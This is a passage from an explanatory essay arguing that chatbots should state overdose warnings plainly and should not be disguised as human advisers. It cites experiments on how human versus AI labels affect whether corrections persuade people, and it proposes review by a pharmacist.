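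Safety also limits how far the chatbot should adapt its reply to persuade him. If he has already taken more than the maximum, he needs medical advice at once, even if he feels well. The chatbot should tell him this even if he is unlikely to listen, and shouldn't leave it out to keep the message short or agreeable.

### Why not pose as a human?

In the experiment on COVID-19 conspiracies, Claude's corrections were more effective when people were told that a human had written them. A company could copy this by giving its chatbot a name, a backstory and a few spelling mistakes. That would deceive users about something they reasonably use to decide how far to trust the advice. Ethics boards can approve brief deception in research if there is a good reason for it and the researchers explain it afterwards, but ordinary users haven't agreed to take part in a study.

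The disguise also doesn't help people tell right corrections from wrong ones. If people discount everything an AI says by the same percentage, hiding the label increases the effect of its mistakes as much as the effect of its sound advice. The man with flu would be more likely to believe a supposed pharmacist, even if the dose was wrong. He might also assume that someone with professional training had checked the answer and would be accountable for it.

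Labeling an AI's correction as human might not work for long, since many people in the COVID-19 experiment and the coding tutorial doubted the human label. Someone who discovers the trick has a new reason to dismiss the correction and probably the next one. Some experiments also found no advantage for the human label, so a company could lose its users' trust without making its corrections more persuasive.

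A company that wants the benefit of human involvement can have a person check the AI's advice. For example, a pharmacist could review what a chatbot says about high-risk medicines, and the reply could state which parts the pharmacist had reviewed. In the fact-checking study by Zhang and colleagues, attributing the work to a human and an AI together raised its perceived quality. The pharmacist can also catch the AI's mistakes before they reach the user, unless the pharmacist defers to the AI, as the Greek teachers did.
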